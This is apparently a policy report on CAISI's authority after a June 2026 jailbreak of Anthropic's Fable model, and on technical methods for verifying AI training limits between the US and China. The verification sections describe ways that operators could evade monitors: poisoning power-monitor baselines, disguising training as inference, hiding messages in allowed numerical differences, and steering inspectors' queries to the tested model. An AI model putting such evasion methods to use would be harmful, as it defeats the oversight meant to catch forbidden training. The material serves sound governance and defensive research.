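The best case for giving CAISI more authority comes from June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after Amazon, a trusted partner, reported a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company shut off customer access to both models. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and argued that other public models had similar weaknesses.

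On June 26 the department let some trusted US organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls altogether, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

Much of this dispute was technical, and in CAISI's specialty. Officials needed to establish how much of Mythos's ability the jailbreak unlocked and whether rival models were just as easy to break. CAISI helped with the details of a decision that other people made. Its director, Chris Fall, took part in talks with Anthropic about restoring access, according to a Politico report relayed in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. But Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff,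 Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

Its recent changes of leadership can't have helped. The White House had removed Burns, the former Anthropic researcher, two months after the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Fall had been in charge for about two months when the controls came. He resigned in July, the third testing chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

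Still, the episode is stronger evidence for giving the government a procedure than for giving CAISI power. The Commerce Department already had enough power to take two leading models off the market, but it had no published test for when to do so and no duty to consult the people who had examined the model. OpenAI ran into the same problem when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

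H.R. 9363 would have included CAISI's director in the discussions, but it would not have required the participants to wait for the test results. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act are a separate attempt to settle when the government may restrict a model.

### Where should the office sit?

The Obernolte-Trahan draft would take CAISI out of NIST and put it directly under the commerce secretary. H.R. 9363 would keep it in NIST and would allow, but not require, a study of moving it elsewhere in the department or making it a separate agency. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered housing it in the departments of Energy, State or War. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could make it reluctant to accept that a profitable American model is dangerous. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

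NIST's lack of power is an advantage in one way, because a developer has less to fear from showing an unreleased model to a measurement agency than to a regulator or the military. CAISI would lose some of this advantage if it moved to the Department of War, and perhaps also if it began licensing auditors.

The administration has been moving the office closer to the White House without any new law. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run it about six months before October's change in reporting lines, according to CNA. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The change may get test results to decision makers sooner, but is unlikely to make the office's leadership more stable. Cairncross lost his job within weeks, and Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for it, according to a person familiar with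 the change cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an independent, industry-led body outside the government, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay its staff much more than NIST does, but the AI companies would have a large say in how strictly it tested them.

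### Doubts about a bigger office

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Kratsios told the July hearing that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. Both House texts would allow special salaries up to the vice president's, a little under $300,000, well below what leading labs pay senior researchers. H.R. 9363 would allow these salaries for only 15 people. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove that limit on the number of people but withdrew it. His own draft has no such limit.

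Some very good people take the job anyway. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety, and AISI's leaders include former team leads from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kratsios hopes to attract others for short "tours of duty". But many people who can do this work learned it at a handful of companies, and Burns lost his job for having worked at one of them. Higher salaries won't solve an administration's hiring problem if it disqualifies people for where they used to work.

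A larger budget wouldn't protect CAISI from political pressure, and might make the office more tempting to control. A statute would help somewhat, since an administration would need Congress to change the law before closing the office. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish evaluations on a schedule, with redactions for security, would probably help more, but neither House text includes these provisions.

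The science of testing may also be too immature to make good use of so much money. Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knows how much CAISI needs. If current tests miss dangerous abilities, running ten times as many could mostly produce false confidence. But better tests also need funding, and H.R. 9363 would create a measurement research program. Because the field is immature, it makes sense to spend heavily on methods at first and expand routine testing as they improve. That would make $20 million a reasonable first step, provided Congress can increase it quickly.

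The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has to do what CAISI says. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that under H.R. 9363 the office could do much the same work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". That seems about right. Voluntary testing can still be useful, since a developer that learns of a flaw before release can fix it, and Congress would need good tests before it could write good rules. But a developer that disliked its results could stop cooperating, and the public might never find out why.

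## What claims about AI development can be verified, and how?

CAISI can test the model a developer hands over, but it can't confirm that customers are using that model, or that the developer isn't training a more dangerous one elsewhere. Verification methods are meant to answer these questions, either for a domestic regulator or for two governments that distrust each other. The international case is much harder because the party under inspection may be able to use a state's hackers and chip factories.

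### From goals to checkable claims

Inspectors can't search a data center for "safe AI". Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Proposals to limit or monitor AI mostly come down to four:

- A party owns no more than a stated number of AI chips.
- A data center is running a finished model for users (inference), not training a new one.
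- A training run stayed under a compute limit.
- The model that customers use is the one that evaluators tested.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification according to whether the developer has declared the work. For declared work, inspectors need to confirm that the developer described it truthfully and that it follows the rules. For undeclared work, they need to confirm that no declared data center is doing extra work and that nobody has a hidden data center. A cheater would choose the method that is easiest to hide, so strong checks on declared training runs achieve little if nobody looks for hidden data centers.

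The survey covers only work that takes thousands of chips for several months. It also does not address whether a given rule is a good one. For example, a training run can stay under a compute limit and still produce a dangerous model.

### Shavit's 2023 proposal

Much of the later work draws on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which took nuclear inspections as its precedent. (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model.) The proposed system would work like this:

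1. Governments track AI chips from the factory to their owners, so that inspectors know which chips exist.
2. At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and stores a hash of them. A hash is a short string computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data, the settings and copies of the weights at various stages.
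4. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors rerun parts of the transcript to confirm it, and then check whether the run broke any rules.

A model's weights are good evidence of how it was trained, because repeating the training with the same data and settings produces nearly the same weights, and a forger would find it very hard to construct a different, plausible training history that also produces them. Refusing to provide a transcript of the training run would count against a developer, as refusing to show its accounts would in a financial audit.

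Shavit gives a formula for how many chips to inspect. When a run occupies a small share of the owner's chips, the formula reduces to roughly

inspections per year ≈ 885 × C / D,

where C is the number of chips the owner has and D is the number of chip-days that a run at the limit would take. The 885 assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 1.16 million chip-days. Inspectors would need to look at fewer than 80 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 of them. With a limit of 10^25, they would need to look at ten times as many. The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the limit doesn't incriminate anyone.

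Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Catching a training run of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world already has about twice as many frontier AI chips as Shavit assumed, so the number of inspectors would roughly double if nothing else changed.

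Shavit acknowledged several gaps in this design. Many chips already sold lack the security features it needs. Climate models and other scientific programs run on the same chips, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell them from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Once somebody has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it without leaving a trace. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that logging weights on chips is one to five years away.

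### What random checks can catch

Many verification methods rely on random checks, because checking everything would cost too much. If a share p of items breaks the rules and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of items are in breach and inspectors check 300, the chance that they find no breach is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is almost the same whether they draw the 300 from ten thousand items or ten billion. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding a breach takes about 3/p checks, where p is the share of items in breach, and twice as many if each check misses half the breaches it lands on.

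| Share of items in breach | Checks for a 95% chance, if every check works | Checks for a 95% chance, if each check misses half of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The formula can overstate inspectors' chance of catching a cheat. It assumes that they have a complete list to draw from, since a site missing from the list can't be drawn, and that the other side can't predict or influence the draw. It also treats p as fixed, when the cheat chooses it. Someone who needs to forge only ten items in a million would face very little risk from 300 checks. A large training run is a good target for sampling because it has to use many chips for a long time, so p can't be that small.

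False alarms are also a problem. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest item, 300 checks of a completely honest developer have about a 95% chance of raising at least one flag. Inspectors would need a slower and much more reliable second check before they accused anyone.

### Rerunning parts of a training record

Several groups have now built working versions of Shavit's transcript check, mostly to catch fraud and errors in research papers. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, along with a hash of the data used. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter the middle of the record without detection. The system then replays a random selection of steps to check whether the resulting weights match the recorded fingerprints. On a model with 2 billion weights,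 the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

*OVIG* (2026) keeps evidence only at the ends of longer stretches of training and accepts small numerical differences between the original and the replay. This added 14.3% to the amount of computing. *SciCheck* (2026) uses the sampling formula directly. Replaying 29 segments takes between one and four seconds of computing and catches at least 95% of runs in which the developer fabricated a tenth of the training.

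This overhead seems tolerable, but the tests used small models and fairly weak opponents. Liu and Sharma's fast version relies on scrambled software that runs on the trainer's own computer, and they assume the trainer can't forge its behavior. That assumption may be good enough for an academic leaderboard, but relying on it against a state intelligence agency would be risky.

Secrecy is also a problem, since someone who replays a training step needs the data, the settings and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the developer did the computation correctly without revealing any of this, but such proofs are still too slow for large models. According to Liu and Sharma, one of the better systems takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

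Scher and Thiergart would instead do the replay in a data center that both sides trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that the parties build and guard it together. The developer's data would enter encrypted, neither side could read it while the checks ran, and only the results would leave. Harack and colleagues list a plan for building such a data center as research that still needs to be done.

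A genuine record shows how many operations a run used, and so whether it stayed under a compute limit. It can't rule out another run on the same chips. Baker and colleagues therefore propose compute accounting, which means adding up all the declared work and comparing it with what the chips could have done in that time, estimated partly from the power they drew.

The margin of error matters a great deal. If 100,000 H100s run for a year at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. A 10% error in that estimate leaves room for a hidden run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model.

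### Matching the deployed model to the tested one

To check whether a public product runs the model that was tested, evaluators can keep a hash of the model's weights when they test it. The developer then logs customers' queries and the answers they receive. Inspectors pick some of these at random, run the tested model on the same queries and compare the results. Sending a few questions to the product won't establish which model answers them, because a dishonest developer might recognize the inspectors' questions and pass them to the model that did well in testing.

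The comparison is difficult because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips do enormous numbers of additions in parallel, and their order can vary. If inspectors have to accept approximate matches, a cheat can pass off small changes to the model as rounding error, or hide messages in the differences that inspectors allow.

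*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this noise isn't random. With the same type of chip, the same software and settings, and the same batch size (the number of queries a chip handles at once), two common inference programs gave results identical to the last bit. The exception was some software for compressed models, in which the order of the additions varies. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the exact results of several kinds of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors wouldn't need the developer's hardware. The developer would have to log one extra number per step, the batch size.

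The arithmetic for this check now exists, at least for models like those Cankaya tried. The check still exposes customers' queries and the model's weights to whoever does the rerun, which is another reason for a jointly guarded data center. It also works only if the developer's log is complete.

### Recording a data center's network traffic

One way to make the log complete is to record all data that enters or leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that does this. Inspectors first make sure that every data cable into the building passes through it. The device overwrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as its exact timing and unused fields in its header. It then sends inspectors only a hash of the content, while the developer stores the content itself.

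Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching content to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. By the sampling formula, 3,200 of these checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreported 0.1% of its records. The developer doesn't have to trust the inspectors' equipment, because an optical splitter on the outgoing line lets it read everything the inspectors receive.

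This would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building over the network. It wouldn't prevent the work, or reveal it if the results stayed inside. Users' queries can contain any text, so someone could still use them to smuggle messages in. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. Harack and colleagues are similarly hopeful about monitoring equipment that sits outside the chip, though they note many open questions about the cost of installing it everywhere.

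### Power meters, and the trouble with reinforcement learning

Power data reveals less than network traffic, so it is easier to share with a rival. Chips can report their own power use, but the operator controls the reporting software and could send inspectors an old recording. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their program could distinguish training, inference and other computing 97% of the time, even for models new to it.

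Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The program caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth method inserts brief updates to a small part of the model between long stretches of inference, and the program caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Detection rose to 98% or more after they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

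*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the inspector records what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how someone might cheat. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

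Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor. The inspector has to make the reference recording on the operator's own chips. If the operator slips about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of the recording that sets the alarm level, the monitor can miss training that runs alongside permitted work. It still raises no alarms on permitted work alone and still flags undisguised training, so the obvious test, which is to try those two cases, would not reveal the tampering.

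Putting probes on every chip may be impractical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter for a whole facility could detect training instead. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, which creates a regular pulse in the power supply. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five-minute samples, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

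A day has 288 five-minute periods, so that would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. They therefore also tested a much stricter alarm on a full day of data, and it caught at least 87% of runs even against the best disguise they found. That disguise varies the amount of work in each step, and in small experiments it roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard.

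These results come from a mathematical model of a data center. The method detects the pulse, which other kinds of computing can also produce.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and a short update adjusts the weights. Writing the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the compute. An ordinary run therefore looks much like the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble, in which inference alternates with short updates. Neither they nor Kimpson recorded any reinforcement learning.

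A developer could also have one data center generate the model's answers and another use them to update the model. Power readings at the first site would correctly indicate inference, but inspectors who saw only those readings would be wrong to conclude that the site played no part in training. Network records would help more, because the answers must be sent to the second site. But the rule would first have to define which of this work counts as training.

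### Building the checks into hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or server that reports on or limits how people use it. Simple versions are common. Many chips run only software that the manufacturer has signed, and Nvidia once used this to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works and can produce a signed statement of which code the chip ran. A developer could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test without showing anyone the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that the versions on current AI chips couldn't yet cover work spread across many chips. They are therefore useful for small jobs but not yet for a frontier training run.

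The most ambitious idea, still only a proposal, is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for it, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers might build it. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a secure enclosure and check the chip's work against agreed rules. Manufacturers could design it into new chips or add it to existing ones. In principle, it could check whether a developer had complied with almost any rule about training, and reveal only the result.

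Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its protections, so inspectors would still have to look for tampering. A government would also worry that a rival's chip contained a back door, and nobody can verify the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Even with a trusted design, new chips would take years to make up much of the world's supply.

Hardware that can detect a forbidden training run could also be made to block one, and a government could misuse that ability against a company that has annoyed it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any blocking.

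Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify detailed rules about what happens inside data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are a little more guarded. They could sketch a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until much more research and testing is done. The prototypes of 2026 don't overturn either judgment. They make replaying records and measuring power look affordable, but they also show that a method can fail quickly when someone tries to fool it.

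### Undeclared chips and hidden data centers

All of these checks apply to chips that inspectors know about. A chip register would record each new AI chip at the factory and every change of owner after that. Inspectors could then visit a random sample to confirm that the registered owner still had them. This would reveal how many chips a company has and where they are, which is commercially sensitive but much less so than its models. A register is feasible because so few companies are involved: TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. (Some proposals would also have chips confirm their own location, an idea that comes up mostly in export control.)

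No complete register of AI chips exists, and it would be hard to add the chips already in use to one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only about 15% of them.

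Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. Large data centers are recognizable by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of rooftop unit as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Small data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records, because they use about as much power as many ordinary businesses.

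These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could completely rule out even a concealed site with 100,000 H100s, though such a site would be hard to keep secret.

People may be the best source on hidden sites. Whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary spying need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues count them among the methods that governments could use soonest. By the sampling formula, if 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is roughly 87%. But a government running a secret project would choose loyal people, watch them closely and frighten them, so the chances wouldn't be independent and the real figure could be far lower. Whistleblowers may also reveal much more than inspectors need to know, so Baker and colleagues would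 limit what whistleblowers can report and keep their reports from the public.

### When less compute is enough

Hidden sites get harder to find as developers learn to train more efficiently. Satellites can probably find a site with the 10,000 H100s needed for a four-month run of 10^26 operations, so a limit at that level is at least close to enforceable. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over three years. Then 1,000 chips could train it in the same time, and nothing about the building would reveal what it was being used for.

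The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill already starts at 10^25 operations, so a foreign site that broke an equivalent limit could be that small today. Splitting training across several sites makes the problem worse, because each site can be smaller still. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

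Some verification methods would still work if dangerous models needed much less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that chips could still be monitored even then, and that new chips can be registered whatever the size of the building that houses them. If governments began tracking chips soon, the untracked chips would mainly be older ones, which wear out and become outdated. Waiting would let many more chips enter use before tracking starts.

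## Who would pay for verification research, and is it worth funding?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on these tools, and called even that count optimistic. It also found that no organization was responsible for having the tools ready if governments needed them soon. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research.

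### What the proposals would build

IFP wants CAISI and industry to jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium. It would decide which claims most need checking, make grants, and give researchers chips to experiment on. Researchers need to tamper with this hardware and sometimes break it, but a single rack of current AI servers can cost over $3 million, more than most university laboratories can afford.

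The consortium would also run prize competitions. Small prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as using power data to work out what a chip is doing. In a larger contest, each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win money for breaking an agreement undetected, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would be a much harder test than the 2026 prototypes have faced, since those were mostly tested against cheating methods their own inventors thought up.

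The last step would be a pilot data center that combines the pieces. IFP also wants the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to build complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science.

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a narrower project to develop the guarantee processor and its tamper-resistant enclosure. The project would demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions and then leave industry to finish the design. DARPA could pay several teams to compete, or a focused research organization, a nonprofit set up to solve one problem, could do all the work.

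Some private work has already started. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals from the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, favored designs that would work on existing chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two companies' projects. Amodo is building a pilot system that reruns samples of the work done on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo is describing its own business, so its optimism about the field should be discounted somewhat.

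| Project | Who would run or fund it | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor and enclosure | DARPA-style program or focused research organization | About $30 million | 3 years |
| Grants for hardware mechanisms | Longview Philanthropy | $2–10 million | Usable within 1–5 years |
| Seed money for a flexHEG organization | Longview Philanthropy | $2–10 million | Working devices in 2–3 years |
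| Cluster for building prototypes | IFP's consortium | Tens of millions of dollars | Not stated |
| Pilot verifiable data center | IFP's consortium | Not stated | Not stated |

IFP cites a RAND estimate for a different project as a rough guide to what the pilot data center might cost. That project is a small data center secure enough to protect model weights from theft. RAND estimated that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale version $277–345 million.

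If the hardware program costs $30 million, the cluster $30 million and the data center $50 million, the total is $110 million, or about $37 million a year over three years. That is more than twice CAISI's entire budget this year and nearly twice the $20 million a year that H.R. 9363 would authorize. CAISI could help lead the consortium, but most of the money would have to come from elsewhere. IFP suggests philanthropists and donated hardware. A 2010 law lets federal agencies run prize competitions with private money, so the prizes may not need new legislation.

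The measurement research program in H.R. 9363 could cover some of this work, but neither that bill nor Liccardo's planned one would give verification its own budget anywhere near this size.

### Why start before there is an agreement?

Supporters argue that verification tools will take years to build, while governments may want an agreement at short notice, perhaps after an accident. Harack and colleagues estimate that it would take about five years of serious effort to be able to verify detailed rules. If that effort starts only after an accident, governments will have to wait or settle for an agreement they can already check. IFP expects they would then rely on intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Opponents of a pause therefore also have a reason to fund this research, since without better tools a pause may be one of the few limits governments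 can enforce.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 5% chance that the United States and China will want an agreement in the next ten years, and a 50% chance that it would then succeed only with the research, the $110 million buys a 2.5% chance of an agreement that would otherwise have failed. The research is worth funding if such an agreement is worth more than $4.4 billion, which is about the damage from four or five of the smallest catastrophes the FRONTIER Act covers, at $1 billion each. If the chance that both countries will want an agreement is only 0.5%, the agreement would have to be worth more than $44 billion.

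Verification research could be useful even without a treaty. Customers could confirm that they were getting the model they paid for, and rival companies could prove to one another that they had kept dangerous virology data out of training. But a domestic regulator can often rely on the threat of legal action, so the most expensive tools are mainly useful between countries.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. A chip register would be a natural first part of such a system.

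### Precedents from nuclear arms control

Governments have often had to decide how much cheating they could risk missing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the talks failed and that the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

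Scientists from rival countries, working together in the Group of Scientific Experts, spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Amodo also cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they ratified it only in 1990, after the experiment and new rules on verification.

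These cases show that joint technical work can come before a political agreement or rescue a stalled one, but not that it is enough. The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. Daley adds that the scientists had an existing arms control system to work within, and that AI is moving too fast for a process that takes twenty years. Daley proposes that laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists test possible verification systems in short rounds, starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

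### The US-Chinese paper of November 2026

American and Chinese experts have begun cooperating unofficially through published research. Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western researchers, published a study of US-China verification on November 24, five days after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The study uses past cooperation to assess what the two countries could and couldn't verify together.

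Shih and colleagues sort verification methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections seem to belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitoring equipment in data centers to the third. Combining them makes sense because their weaknesses differ. For example, a whistleblower might reveal a hidden data center that a proof about a declared training run can't detect.

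The paper also considers how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. This may be its most useful part, since neither government is likely to accept equipment that the other designed alone. It concludes that some mechanisms are much more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides would accept will take more research and testing, with public authorities and industry involved.

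Other Chinese experts have made similar arguments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's center for international security, Dong calls for replicable tests and tamper-evident records of what models do. Dong writes that cryptography can already supply proofs that don't reveal a model's secrets, though these are still too slow for large models. It is unclear how far these views reflect the Chinese government's.

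### The US-China AI Dialogues

The official talks are less ambitious. They grew out of Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks excluded chip export controls, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

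The next day Bessent announced the "USA-China AI Dialogues". He wanted the two sides to define protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. On September 26, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up the incident channel and hold a dialogue in November. Trump was less enthusiastic about sharing, saying that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

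Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the incident channel was not yet working in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that senior officials were still relying mostly on direct contact with one another.

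Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and announced no major breakthrough. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

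The promise would be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful about checking what happens in data centers, but they expect severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons. Verifying a general's decision would probably be no easier than verifying those rules.

A more basic problem with the incident channel is that a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. In China, several agencies share the responsibility, and many of the people with the most technical knowledge work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' models. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would help in the US.

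Each government would choose what to tell the other through the channel, so it isn't a form of verification. Exchanging test methods could be a step toward verification, though. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests on a model with public weights and compared results, they could practice working together without exposing anyone's secrets. IFP suggests also using the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies the two countries would accept, and whether they or a third party should do the checking.

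### Leaked secrets, study by rivals and false confidence

Verification can reveal more than either side intends. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. Daley notes that this information could also show how quickly a country can mobilize compute and which sites do national security work. Sharing only summaries would help less than it seems, because a rival could combine them with satellite images and hiring records, and analyze them again years later with better AI.

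Daley worries about a vicious circle in which a country that fears spying hands over less data, which makes the other side less sure that it is complying and leads it to demand more access. Better analysis can make this worse, because inspectors can extract more secrets from the same data. Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected country check what inspectors collected and kept. The network recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed is an attempt at this. Daley considers it unproven that such methods would work against a hostile state, which is a reason to test them before anyone has to negotiate over them.

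A rival could also study the tools and learn how to defeat them. But China and the United States would each insist on examining any device before allowing it into their data centers, so verification can't depend on a secret design. IFP's hardware proposal favors open development so that outside experts can find flaws and come to trust the design. Daley would let a trusted panel keep the most sensitive attack methods secret and publish its conclusions.

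Longview Philanthropy answers the point about cheating by distinguishing open cheating from secret cheating. Hardware probably can't stop a government that is willing to tamper with it openly, but everyone would then know about the breach. The tools are meant for a government that wants to cheat secretly, and they only have to make cheating riskier or more expensive than it is worth. This is a good answer as long as the other side would respond to a breach.

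False confidence is a more serious danger, because a monitor that misses hidden training gives the same result as one that had nothing to find. Kimpson showed how an operator could cause such a miss by tampering with the reference recording. Even when a monitor does detect a forbidden run, it is too late to prevent anything if the developer has already finished and copied the model. Independent red teams that publish their failures, as Lucid's does, would help governments judge how much to rely on a tool.

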